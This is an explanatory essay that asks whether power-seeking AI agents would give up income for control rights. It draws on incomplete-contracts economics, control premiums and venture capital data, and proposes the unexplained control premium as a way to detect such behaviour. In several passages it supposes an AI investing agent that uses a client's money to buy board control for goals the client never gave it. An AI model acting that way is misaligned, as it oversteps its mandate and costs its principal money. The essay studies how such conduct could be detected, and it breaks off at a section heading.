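# Would Power-Seeking AI Agents Give Up Cash Flow to Gain Control Rights?

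## The question, and the meaning of cash flow and control rights

An investor who buys part of a company can get two things: a claim on what the company earns and a say in how it operates. An ordinary share provides both, since it pays a dividend and carries a vote. Contracts can separate the two, and some buyers accept less income in return for more say. Economists have studied this exchange for decades. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, worry that AI agents (systems that plan and act on someone's behalf with little supervision) might gather influence simply because it helps with almost any goal. Would such a power-seeking agent regularly give up income for control, and could a record of its deals serve as a warning?

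Suppose an AI agent invests money for a client who has asked only for income. It can choose between two deals at the same price. Deal A is worth 100 in expected income and carries no votes. Deal B carries control of the board of directors, and its expected income is 80 if the agent never uses its votes and leaves the managers alone. The agent picks B. That could be a shrewd decision, a blunder or a reason to worry, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

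### What the two deals contain

Deal A consists of *cash-flow rights*, which are claims to the income that an asset or firm produces. Non-voting shares are the simplest example, and the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is close to one. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company, with no board seat and no other governance or information rights. The shares do have votes, but the government agreed to cast them with Intel's board.

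Deal B adds *control rights*, the authority to decide what happens to an asset or firm, for example through votes, board seats or vetoes. A lender with a veto over the sale of a factory has some control over the factory without owning any of it. Control of a company rests mainly with its board. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) explains that the board usually hires, evaluates and fires top managers and ratifies general strategy, while shareholders vote on certain large matters, which may include big acquisitions, asset sales and the election of directors. Kaplan and Stromberg read the contracts behind 213 investments by venture capital firms, which fund young companies, and found that the parties allocated income, board seats and votes separately. Parties can do this by issuing non-voting stock or by agreeing explicitly on who elects which directors.

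Someone can also hold a larger share of a company's control than of its income. Founders who take a company public often keep a special class of shares. Shobe (2025) calls these dual-class structures a common way for insiders to keep control, because they give insiders voting rights larger than their economic stake.

Control is harder to divide than income. A buyer with 9.9 percent of the shares gets 9.9 percent of a dividend, but their votes can affect a decision to close a plant only if the other votes are split. Control also takes different forms, and *When Should Control Be Shared?* distinguishes shared ownership from veto rights. When there are many decisions to make, shared ownership can bundle rights that a contract with specific vetoes would keep separate. "Control of the board" in deal B is therefore an imprecise description, and pricing it would require listing the decisions it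 covers.

No such list is ever complete. A warehouse lease may fix the rent, the length of the lease and the duty to repair the roof, but have no clause about landing delivery drones on it. The lease is an *incomplete contract*, one with no provision for some situation that may arise. The right to decide whatever the contract and the law leave open, such as whether drones may land, is a *residual control right*. The idea comes from work that the economist Oliver Hart began with Sanford Grossman in 1983. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that they had been asking why one firm would ever buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. They came to think that ownership is the right to decide what the contract leaves out. This idea led to the property rights theory of the firm, an account of who should own what when contracts have gaps.

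The same gap exists whenever someone grants permission in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Hart's idea to personal data. A person who consents today cannot list the uses a dataset will have in five years, because nobody has thought of them yet. If the company that holds the data decides on new uses, it will exploit them. If the person decides, the company must ask for approval each time. A trusted intermediary could decide on the person's behalf, but may have interests of its own.

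That last arrangement is close to the position of the AI agent in the example. Its client is what economists call a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The client's instruction to get income is itself an incomplete contract, because it does not mention votes. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare specifying an AI system's rewards to writing a contract that is bound to have gaps. They conclude that even though such agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

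### Why a buyer might take the 80

The innocent explanation for giving up cash flow to gain control is that control earns money. *Decision rights, capital structure, and efficiency* (Fioriti, Hernández Chanto and Ordóñez Calafi, 2025) sets out a simple version of this logic: payoffs come only from rights to the cash flows, but decision rights still have value because whoever holds them can change the odds of those cash flows. If the agent expects to replace a weak chief executive and raise its income by 30, deal B is worth 110. The client should welcome that choice, and an agent with no interest in power would make it too.

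Some of the money a shareholder makes from control never shows up as income on the shares. In finance, *private benefits of control* are whatever the controlling party gains from control and does not share with the other investors. They include the satisfaction of being in charge, but Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, find it "hard to justify multimillion dollars premia with the pure pleasure of command." They point to more ordinary ways to profit. A controlling shareholder can have the company buy supplies from another firm he owns at slightly above the fair price, or hear of an investment opportunity in the boardroom and take it up elsewhere.

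Other buyers pay for control because it serves a goal other than money. Hart, describing a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, mentions the manager who gets "psychic satisfaction from pursuing a vision for the company", which the manager cannot transfer to an investor by contract. Buying control for such a goal need not be sinister. A conservation charity, for example, might buy a majority of a timber company to stop the logging. But it would be troubling if an agent used a client's money to buy control for a goal the client never gave it.

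Some buyers simply overpay, and AI agents can too. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and most AI agents. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that left them worse off than no deal in 19.2 percent of negotiations. For the mid-range and top models, the figure was between 0.0 and 0.6 percent. The negotiations were about supply terms, not votes, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but they make incompetence a less plausible explanation when a capable agent overpays than when a weak one does.

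An agent's mistakes matter most for this question when they are systematic. Hadfield and Koh argue that errors by AI shoppers leave market prices undistorted if each shopper is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero, but that this no longer holds if the agents lean systematically one way. Something similar should hold across one agent's deals. Random errors would make it overpay for income about as often as for votes. A steady lean towards votes would not average out, and from outside it would look much like a preference for control. Yet it need not come from any goal, since a model might have absorbed from business writing the notion that serious investors buy majority stakes.

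### The premium and what remains of it

The *control premium* is the extra amount a buyer pays, or the income it gives up, to get control along with a claim to income. In the example it is 20. In real markets it usually appears as a price difference. Dyck and Zingales describe two Israeli investors who bought 53 percent of Israel Corporation, and control with it, in January 1999 at a reported 508 shekels a share. After the announcement the shares traded at 363 shekels. The buyers had paid 40 percent more per share than the market value of the income alone. Because they bought 53 percent of the company, the premium was about 21 percent of the value of all its equity.

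By itself this is no evidence of a taste for power. Dyck and Zingales use such premiums to estimate private benefits, much of which they take to be money. For a question about power-seeking, that money has to come off first. The *unexplained control premium* is the part left after subtracting what control is expected to earn for the buyer:

unexplained control premium = control premium − expected money from control

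Suppose the agent expects to gain 12 from replacing the chief executive and 5 from a better supply contract for another business its client owns. These gains explain 17 of the 20, leaving 3 unexplained. If it expects to gain 30 in total, the unexplained amount is −10, and deal B was a bargain. The expected gains should be net of the costs of control. Dyck and Zingales mention that a large block leaves its owner poorly diversified, and that the controller of a failing company may lose reputation or face legal liability.

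Risk aversion can also look like a preference for control. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve language models choose among assets that differed in expected return and in how much the return could vary. All were risk-averse, some much more than others. Such an agent might prefer a steady 80 to an uncertain 100 even if it didn't care about controlling the board. The comparison between A and B therefore works only if the two income streams are equally risky or have been adjusted for the difference in risk.

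The remainder after all these subtractions still reflects a mix of goals other than money, plain mistakes, and any error in the forecast of what control would earn, so power-seeking is only one of several possible explanations for it.

### Power-seeking, and two questions about it

*Power-seeking* means acquiring more resources, options or influence than the assigned task needs, because they help with many possible goals. The reason to expect it is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. For example, an agent that runs a hospital and one that makes paperclips could both benefit from more money, more computing power and fewer people able to overrule them.

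Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that statements of the thesis conflate the claim that power would help agents reach their goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Measuring the income an agent gives up for power would provide evidence about the second claim, because it would show how much the agent will sacrifice for power. Arguments that power is useful cannot establish this. But an agent's willingness to overpay by 20 for a board majority would not show that it would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is the claim Thorstad mainly contests.

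The first question is whether a power-seeking agent would make the trade regularly, across unrelated assets. One deal proves little, because a buyer who pays extra for control of a newspaper may have ideas about newspapers. If the same buyer also pays extra for control of a dairy, a shipping line and a data centre, explanations that depend on the particular asset become less plausible. Yet it isn't obvious that a power-seeking agent would behave like this. Money is also a form of power, and the 20 it gave up could have bought something more useful than control of a dairy. An agent that takes control now because control will bring in more money over thirty years is a harder case still. It might be seeking power in every ordinary sense and yet pay no unexplained premium, if the forecast covers the full thirty years.

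The other question is whether an observer could tell that an agent had given up cash flow for control. The price and the votes are often on record, but not the money the buyer expects to make from control. That figure is the buyer's own forecast, and here the buyer would be the agent under suspicion. Dyck and Zingales faced a similar difficulty with human buyers. A controlling shareholder can take value for himself only where nobody could prove it in court, so he has good reason to hide the amount they wanted to measure.

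### Two literatures and a missing measurement

The economics of control and the theory of power-seeking developed separately but have begun to overlap. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes both in a short list of open problems. One problem is how to think about actions that a contract can and cannot cover when the agent is an AI whose goals may differ from its user's. The next is how the balance between safety and usefulness changes if developers train an agent to care little about the future, so that it has less reason to seek power. For background, the agenda recommends work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who in 2018 framed the problem of giving AI the right goals as one of incomplete contracting.

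*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) builds a property rights model of who should decide whether an AI agent may operate a person's online account: the platform, the user, or the platform only when the agent fails a certified standard. The model centres on residual control over the agent's access, and the agent itself does not bid for control of anything.

No published study appears to have offered an AI system a choice like A or B and worked out what it would pay for the votes. *SysAdmin* (2026) puts models in charge of a simulated computer system and measures how often they seek power, but doesn't put a price on that power. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses the right method, but for other goods. It infers from a model's choices how much it would pay for features of a product, and compares the results with human ones. Buchanan and Foster's menus would need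 only one more column, for votes. In their results, the models ranked assets consistently, but the strength of a preference shifted when an option moved to a different place on the menu or when a plainly inferior third option appeared. These shifts affected a model's choices only when it was close to indifferent. The most an agent would pay for control is the amount that makes it indifferent between A and B, so the menu's design could affect the estimate.

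## Why owning an asset matters when contracts leave gaps

We can't infer that an AI agent wants power from what it pays for votes unless we know what a buyer who cares only about money would pay. The property rights theory of the firm offers a way to work this out. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) built the first model, with two firms and two managers. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended it to many people and many assets. In both models, control can be worth a good deal of money to someone who will never receive a dividend.

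### A power plant next to a coal mine

Hart illustrates the theory with a power plant that plans to burn coal from the mine next door. The two owners can sign a contract fixing the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years. But coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can list them all in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant's owner can ask for cleaner coal, but the mine's owner can charge a high price for the switch, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive.

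This is *hold-up*, which means using bargaining power over a partner who has already made an investment that is worth less elsewhere. Here the investment is the plant's location. A plant owner who sees the problem coming may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport to avoid depending on one of them. The fear of hold-up can therefore prevent a good investment even if hold-up never happens.

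Buying the mine in advance solves the problem for the plant owner, who can then order the mine's manager to dig the cleaner coal and can replace her if she refuses. But the purchase creates a similar problem for the manager. When she owned the mine, she could act on an idea for running it better and keep the gains. As an employee, she needs permission, and her boss can demand a share of the gains in return, so she has less reason to look for ideas.

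Economists had already explained why contracts between separate firms go wrong. Grossman and Hart objected that this did not explain why a merger should help, since an owner who becomes an employee is just as self-interested as before, or what limits the size of firms if mergers always help. Their answer to both is that a merger changes who decides the matters the contract leaves open. The buyer gains the right to decide them, and the seller loses it. The buyer might promise to interfere only when that helps everyone, but no court could enforce the promise, because nobody can specify these residual rights in advance.

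Hart and Moore define ownership more narrowly, as the right to exclude other people from an asset. This gives the owner some indirect control over people, since workers who need a machine have a reason to please whoever decides who may use it. The owner of a supplier can dismiss one worker and keep the rest of the staff and the machines, whereas a customer who dislikes that worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

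### The model step by step

The theory describes a relationship between two parties that unfolds in this order:

1. The parties agree on who owns which assets. They can't usefully agree on anything else, because the later decisions are too complicated to describe in advance.
2. Each party invests at its own expense, for example by learning a skill or setting up a production process. Both can see what the other has done, but neither could prove it in court.
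3. The uncertainty clears, and it becomes obvious what needs doing. The parties bargain over how to share the gains from doing it together. If the talks fail, each goes its own way with the assets it owns.

What a party would get on its own is its *fallback*. The parties never end up there, because the model assumes that they have the same information and that bargaining costs nothing, so they always reach a deal. But the fallbacks determine how they share the money. If they split the gains equally, each party receives:

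payoff = own fallback + ½ × (value of cooperating − both fallbacks) − cost of own investment

In *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, Moore explains that each party therefore gives half weight to what its investment adds to the joint project and half to what it adds to its own fallback. For the best joint result, it should give full weight to the project and none to the fallback. Moore assumes that an investment adds less outside the relationship than inside it, so both parties invest too little. Owning more assets makes a party's investment more useful in its fallback, which moves its investment closer to the level that is best for the joint result. But it also takes those assets away from the other party. Moore attributes to the economist Bengt Holmstrom a comparison of assets to a limited supply of bargaining chips.

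In Grossman and Hart's model, ownership matters only when the contract has several gaps at once. The parties could reach the best outcome whoever owned the assets if the contract could specify their investments, specify their later decisions, or transfer one party's benefits to the other.

### What a profit-seeker pays for a plant that earns nothing

Suppose S develops a drink that only one bottling plant can produce, and D distributes it. S puts *i* units of work into the recipe, at a cost of *i*²/2. If S and D cooperate, the drink earns 10*i*. No contract can specify *i*. If they don't cooperate, D earns nothing whoever owns the plant, because D has nothing to sell without the recipe and the plant earns nothing by itself.

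If D owns the plant, S's fallback is also zero, since S has nowhere to make the drink. The whole 10*i* is a gain from cooperating, and S gets half of it. S chooses *i* to maximise 5*i* − *i*²/2. Each extra unit of work brings in 5 and costs *i*, so S stops at *i* = 5. S nets 25 − 12.5 = 12.5, and D gets 25.

If S owns the plant, it could make the drink and sell it through worse distributors for 6*i*. That leaves only 4*i* to bargain over. S gets 6*i* + 2*i* = 8*i*, so it invests 8 and nets 64 − 32 = 32, while D gets 16.

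| | S invests | S nets | D gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D owns the plant | 5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| S owns the plant | 8 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Best joint investment | 10 | depends on the split | depends on the split | 50 |

Owning the plant makes S better off by 19.5, so S will pay up to that much for it. D loses 9 by giving it up and will accept any price above 9. At a price of 14, both gain. S has then paid 14 for an asset with no dividend, and would have chosen it over a bond worth 14. S cares only about profit, even though this choice looks like a strong preference for control over income. The control premium is 14 and the expected money from control is 19.5, so the unexplained premium is −5.5.

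Most of S's 19.5 gain comes at D's expense. If S had kept its investment at 5, owning the plant would still have raised its income by 15, and D's would have fallen by the same amount. The remaining 4.5 comes from S working harder on the recipe. That extra work also gives D back 6 of the 15 it lost.

S never uses its right to sell through another distributor, which it paid for, because a deal with D always pays better. But having that right gets S better terms from D. Grossman and Hart point out that investment in their model responds to an outcome that never occurs. This matters for the choice between deals A and B, where B's income was 80 if the agent never used its votes. Unused votes can still earn the agent money if they change how other people behave. S's gain, like many private benefits of control, appears in its dealings with D, not in the asset's own accounts.

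The figure of 19.5 depends heavily on how the bargaining works. When the parties split the gains equally, S benefits from its fallback even though it would never choose to leave. If the parties instead halve the total unless one of them could do better by leaving, S as owner gets 6*i*, invests 6 and nets 18, so the plant is worth only 5.5 to it. If other distributors would bring in just 4*i*, S would do better taking half the total than leaving, and the plant would be worth nothing to it. Moore credits de Meza and Lockwood with showing in 1998 that a change to this kind of bargaining can overturn the theory's predictions. It also makes it harder to subtract the expected money from a control premium, since two reasonable models of the same deal give 19.5 and 5.5.

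### Who should own the asset, and who will pay for it

S should own the plant, because the two parties together make 48 if S owns it and 37.5 if D does. Only S invests, so only S's incentives matter. When both parties invest, Grossman and Hart conclude that control should generally go to one party if its investment matters much more than the other's. If both investments are important, separate ownership may be best, because two moderate investments can be better than one large and one tiny. In their version of the model, an owner can also invest too much, so concentrating control may reduce what the parties make together even when the other side's investment is irrelevant.

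Grossman and Hart test the idea on insurance, where the asset is the list of clients. Much of an agent's reward for serving clients well comes later, as commissions on renewed policies. If the company owns the list and then raises prices or cuts service, clients leave and the agent loses those commissions. An agent who owns the list can move the clients to another insurer. Ownership by agents should therefore be more common where good service affects renewals. Grossman and Hart found that agents who owned their lists generated about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance. In life insurance, where customers rarely switch, the figure was about 12 percent.

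The best owner of an asset is sometimes someone who makes no investment. Hart and Moore imagine a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is the only possible customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later strike a deal with both of the others and expects a third of the 240. That is 80, less than the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and needs only the tycoon's agreement. The chef then expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. If the skipper can make a similar investment too, the tycoon is the best owner, because the chef and the skipper have to deal with him anyway and neither can demand a share of the other's gains. By similar reasoning, assets that are useless without each other, such as the yacht's hull and its galley, should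 have the same owner.

The amount a party will pay for control can differ from the amount its control adds to the total. S would pay 19.5 for the plant, although S's ownership adds only 10.5 to what the two parties make together. The other 9 is D's loss. S could be just as eager to own the plant even if its ownership reduced that total.

Suppose D also invests, by building a sales network. Investing *j* units costs D *j*²/2 and adds 20*j* if D and S cooperate. If D owns the plant, it could instead use the network to sell other drinks, for 12*j*. Without the plant, the network is worth nothing to D on its own. The same steps as before show that S nets 76.5 and D nets 153 if D owns the plant, while S nets 132 and D nets 66 if S owns it. S would pay up to 55.5 for control, but D won't sell for less than 87. D therefore keeps the plant, and their combined payoff is 229.5 rather than the 198 it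 would be if S owned it.

Now suppose S also values control at 35 for reasons unrelated to money. It will pay up to 90.5, and D will sell. At a price of 88, S pays 32.5 more than control will earn it, and the two parties' joint income falls by 31.5. If S is an AI agent spending a client's money, the client loses the 32.5. A preference for control is easiest to see when, as here, the purchase lowers joint income. In the original example, the same preference might have gone unnoticed, because S had good financial reasons to buy the plant and could have paid 14 with or without it.

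The party that should have control may also be unable to pay for it, a problem central to Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's model of company finance. The theory also assumes that owners can exercise their rights. Foss and Foss (2014), in *Coasian and modern property rights economics*, criticise it for assuming that ownership is perfectly defined and enforced, whereas an older tradition in economics put effective control first. Some versions of that tradition hold that even a thief has property rights in what he has stolen, as long as he can keep it. Grossman and Hart recognise a related limit, since a client who buys a one-lawyer firm may get no more out of the lawyer than before.

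### Could a clever contract replace ownership?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that the assumption of gaps in contracts is hard to reconcile with the rest of the property rights model. The plant owner in Hart's example can't list every impurity, but must be able to estimate how much hold-up might cost, because otherwise the owner would have no reason to build elsewhere. Someone who can foresee possible payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. The remaining difficulty is getting people to report those payoffs truthfully at that point.

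Hart explains a device that would get the mine's manager to reveal her true cost of supplying clean coal. Suppose she must announce this cost and says it is 10. The plant's owner can challenge her by claiming it is 6. She then pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to supply at 8, halfway between the two figures. If her cost is 6, she gains by accepting, which proves that she lied, and the fine goes to the plant's owner. If her cost is 10, she refuses, and the plant's owner has to pay a fine to the third party for a false challenge. Because the manager foresees this, she tells the truth and nobody challenges her. A contract can then use her true cost to give her the same incentives as owning the mine.

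A device of this kind could also help S and D. If it established the value of S's work, D could keep the plant and pay S the full 10*i* minus a fixed fee of 30. S would invest 10 and net 20, and D would get 30. Both would do better than when D owned the plant under the old contract, and their total of 50 would be more than either form of ownership achieved. S would then have no reason to pay for the plant.

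Maskin and Tirole question whether the models explain why the cost of writing contracts matters in practice, without denying that it does. They find that nearly all the models in the literature meet the conditions for their result.

One reply is that the parties can renegotiate. The device works because lying leads to a costly outcome. But if a fine is about to go to a third party, the manager and the plant's owner would both rather tear up the contract and share the money. A manager who expects this has less to fear from a failed lie. Hart and Moore answer Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1999) with a model that gives contractual gaps a rigorous basis. According to Hart, the case for ownership survives if the parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties, and can always renegotiate.

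Maskin and Tirole also answered this objection. The parties could register the contract publicly and agree that if either produced evidence of a later deal, the other would owe a large penalty. Each would then have a reason to report any secret renegotiation. If at least one party dislikes risk, a fine of random size can replace the third party. The uncertainty hurts the party who pays, and the fine can be designed so that the party who receives it gains nothing on balance.

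Hart says he is not very comfortable with the assumptions his own side needs. He gives more weight to the fact that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no real contract that used such a device. He concludes that people are not fully rational, and his later work with Moore starts from people's sense of fairness instead. In their account, a contract sets expectations, and someone who feels short-changed retaliates by doing worse work while still keeping to its terms. Hart and two colleagues tested this in a laboratory by letting buyers choose between a fixed price and a flexible one. Fully rational buyers would all have chosen the flexible price, but many chose the fixed one and did better with it, because sellers who had agreed to it rarely retaliated.

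Another problem is that the device needs both sides to know exactly what the other knows. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that a standard device of this type fails to produce even approximately truthful reports if that condition is even slightly violated. Roughly, a buyer who hears a surprising cost may assume that the seller knows something, rather than that she is lying, and so may not challenge her. Aghion and colleagues also argue that outside options can help when information is imperfect, and that these options can reflect asset ownership. Ownership would then regain some of the role that Maskin and Tirole had taken from it.

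How strong this reply is depends on which doubts are realistic. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, so it analyzes only a narrower class of doubts. But experiments suggest that these devices can fail even without any doubts. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2017), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues gave people perfect information about a good's value and still found a substantial number of failures to tell the truth.

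If people avoid such contracts because they find them confusing or don't trust each other to follow the logic, capable AI agents may be able to use them. The result about small doubts is harder for them to avoid, because it applies even to fully rational parties, and two very intelligent agents can still be slightly unsure what the other knows.

### Would AI-drafted contracts make control cheaper?

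AI might also close gaps simply by writing longer contracts. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses this using a model by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who distinguish the cost of drafting a contract from the cost of proving a breach later. Suppose a contract defines ten grades of performance. Adding an eleventh means distinguishing it from all ten, so the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of grades, while each new grade adds less value than the last. Even a tiny drafting cost therefore leaves gaps. The cost of proving a breach doesn't have this effect, because the parties pay it only for the outcome that occurs.

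Rinehart infers that AI should make contracts more complete, because language models can draft clauses for unlikely events at almost no cost. The economic model implies, though, that some gaps would remain as long as drafting cost anything.

A useful clause might guarantee S some access to the plant even while D owns it. Suppose this gives S a fallback of 3*i*. S then gets 3*i* plus half of the remaining 7*i*, or 6.5*i*. It invests 6.5 and nets about 21.1 without owning the plant. Owning it would still bring S 32, so the most S would pay for control falls from 19.5 to about 10.9. If the clause gave S the full 6*i*, control would be worth nothing to it.

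But a clause like this helps only if S can enforce it. Rinehart doubts that data logs or an AI system's explanations of its actions would meet legal standards of proof. He also notes that US states prohibit nonlawyers from drafting legal documents for others, and he expects courts to apply these rules to AI agents.

Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013) describes a paper in which Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that people leave gaps deliberately, since explicit clauses can make later renegotiation harder. For example, a supplier who has secured a detailed promise about ash may resent any request to revisit it. On this view, even free drafting would close the gaps that people left to save money but not those they left to preserve goodwill.

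Better drafting might not reduce the value of control much if most of that value comes from events nobody foresaw. An AI model can list a thousand foreseeable impurities in a contract, but the owner still decides what to do about one that nobody thought of. If AI also speeds up the discovery of new uses for land, data or machines, the right to decide about those uses could become more valuable even as contracts get longer. No one seems to have measured which effect is larger.

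If the value of control falls, we should draw a different conclusion about a buyer who pays the same price. Paying 19 for the plant was a reasonable investment when S had no guaranteed access to it. With the access clause, 19 is about 8 more than control will earn. Someone comparing an agent's purchases over several years would therefore have to read the contracts related to each asset before concluding that the agent had begun to pay extra for power.

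## What investors, founders and test subjects give up for control

In the bottling example, the drinks maker wanted the plant only for the money it would bring. Founders often want other things from a company too. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) analyses a contract between a founder with no money, who cares about income and the other rewards of running a business, and a wealthy investor who cares only about income. We can use this model to work out how much income such a founder would give up for control, then compare the answer with what people give up in real deals and experiments.

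### A founder who needs 120

Suppose a founder needs 120 to start a company, and an investor will provide it in return for all the cash the company later produces. After a year, the company is equally likely to be in a bad state or a good one, and someone must decide whether to close it or continue. In the bad state, closing brings in 90. Continuing brings in only 50, but the founder enjoys running the company and values that at 30. In the good state, closing brings in 160, while continuing brings in 150 and gives the founder the same 30 of enjoyment. Her enjoyment is a private benefit of control, which she can't transfer to the investor.

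The contract is incomplete, so it can only set who decides. Who decides may depend on something a court can check, such as earnings, which we assume here reveal the state. Several investors want the deal, so if they expect to get back more than 120, the founder receives the difference in cash at the start.

| Who decides | Bad state | Good state | Expected cash | Founder's cash | Founder's expected enjoyment |
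|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The investor, always | investor closes: 90 | investor closes: 160 | 125 | 5 | 0 |
| The founder, in the good state only | investor closes: 90 | founder continues: 150 | 120 | 0 | 15 |
| The founder, always | founder continues: 50 | founder continues: 150 | 100 | no deal | no deal |

An investor with full control closes the company in both states, leaving the founder with 5 in cash. If the founder has control in the good state, she keeps the company going. Expected cash then falls to 120, just enough to repay the investor, so she gives up her 5 in cash for a 50% chance of enjoyment worth 30, or 15 on average.

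No investor will invest if the founder has control in both states. She would continue even in the bad state, so the investor would put in 120 and get back 100 on average. Paying her to close in the bad state wouldn't cover the loss. Closing brings in an extra 40, but she would need at least 30 of that to compensate for her lost enjoyment. If she accepted 30, the investor would keep 60 in the bad state and 105 on average, still 15 less than the investment.

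Control matters so much here because the founder lacks money. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, points out that an investor can usually pay a founder to give way, but a founder with no money can't pay the investor. Suppose the investor has full control and is about to close the company in the good state. Continuing would cost the investor 10 and give the founder 30, so the founder would be willing to pay 10 to keep it open. But she has only the 5 she received at the start. With another 5 in savings, she could leave the investor in charge and buy this one decision. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, notes that founders in the model may build up cash reserves for this purpose. A buyer with plenty of money may therefore need fewer formal control rights than a poor one who wants the same decisions.

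How much control a founder can keep also depends on how much money she needs. In this example, investors would accept founder control in both states if she needed 100 or less. Between 100 and 120, she has to give up control in the bad state, and between 120 and 125 she can't have sole control in either. Above 125, nobody invests. Vauhkonen's *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (2003) describes this order in general terms and adds a step in which the two sides share control. If they disagree, the outcome is like a coin toss, as when an outside director casts a deciding vote that neither side can predict.

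Sharing control can help a founder who needs slightly more money than she could raise while keeping full control in the good state. Suppose she needs 122 and accepts a coin toss for control in that state. The investor then expects 90 in the bad state and 155 in the good one, or 122.5 overall. The founder gets 0.5 in cash and 7.5 in expected enjoyment, instead of the 3 in cash that full investor control would leave her.

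### What the founder gets for her 5

The founder's control premium in the original example is 5. Control brings her no cash, so the unexplained control premium is also 5. But she wants control because she likes running this particular company, not because she seeks power as a means to many possible goals.

Another founder could sign the same contract for financial reasons. Hart's examples of private benefits include a better reputation, which helps a founder in later deals. If continuing in the good state would raise her future earnings by 10, the chance of this is worth 5 to her at the start, which explains the whole premium. An observer who read only the contract couldn't tell the two founders apart.

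Optimism could also explain why founders want control. Bolton recalls that he and Aghion first built the model around a founder who had no private benefits but was more confident than the investor about risky projects. Almost all their colleagues advised them to drop the difference of opinion, because they could not expect economists to accept a second departure from standard theory in a paper that already relied on incomplete contracts. The optimistic founder also wanted to keep control when things went well and was willing to give it up when they went badly, but she wanted it because she expected her own decisions to earn more.

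The price also doesn't measure how much she values control. She would have given up as much as 15 for control in the good state, but she gave up only 5 because investors were competing and control cost them only that much. A deal like this puts a lower limit on what control is worth to the buyer, and the true value could be several times higher.

Hart also mentions controllers who give important jobs to incompetent friends or relatives. But private benefits don't always waste money. Dyck and Zingales point out that when an executive takes up an opportunity she heard of in the boardroom, her company may not have wanted it and could probably have sold the information for very little. In that case, it may be efficient for her to pursue it herself.

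### Income, votes and board seats in venture deals

Venture capital resembles the model fairly closely, since a small group of investors deals directly with a founder who needs money. Kaplan and Stromberg read contracts from 14 venture capital firms, which had invested in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The investors held roughly half of the claims to income, the founders 30 percent, and employees and others 20 percent.

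The investors had a majority of votes in 53 percent of the financings and the founders in 24 percent. Neither side had one in the other 24 percent, so shared control is common. On the board, neither side had a majority in 61 percent of cases, and outsiders whom both sides had to approve held the deciding votes. Founders tended to have a larger share of the board seats than of the income. The median ratio of seat share to income share was 1.12 for founders and 0.89 for investors.

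Many contracts also moved control from one side to the other as events unfolded, as the model predicts. In one, the investors would gain voting control if earnings fell below an agreed amount. If founders missed all their targets, the proportion of financings in which investors had a voting majority would rise from 53 to 69 percent, and the proportion with a founder majority would fall to 12 percent. In 95 percent of the financings, investors kept their extra control only until the company floated on the stock market on good enough terms, when they had to exchange their special shares for ordinary ones. The typical contract required a share price of at least three times what the investors had paid, which is a return of 31 percent a year over four years.

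This fits the founder's example, where the investor decides in the bad state, but Hart points out that the model doesn't require it. A very successful company might outgrow its founder, and the investor should then take over in the good state. Hart suggests that venture contracts avoid this because few founders would work hard for success if it meant losing their job.

The contracts don't show how much income anyone gave up for control. Measuring that would require two offers to the same founder that differed only in income and, say, one board seat. Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem. Kaplan and Stromberg found that terms that were tough on founders tended to appear together, so investors with majorities of votes and board seats were also more likely to make the founder's shares depend on meeting targets. A founder with little bargaining power may get less income and less control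 than one with more, even if both would trade income for control at the same rate. A search for founders with little income and a lot of control could therefore miss the trade even if every founder in the sample had made it.

Company valuations come closer to measuring the price of control. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), by the management scholar Noam Wasserman, found that American start-ups were worth less when their founders still controlled the board or held the chief executive's job than when they had given up control. Founders may be sacrificing wealth to stay in charge, or the most promising companies may attract investors strong enough to demand control. A company's value also isn't the same as its founder's wealth. A founder with 60 percent of a company worth 10 million is as rich as one with 30 percent of a company worth 20 million, and has twice the percentage stake to vote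 with.

### What buyers pay for a controlling block

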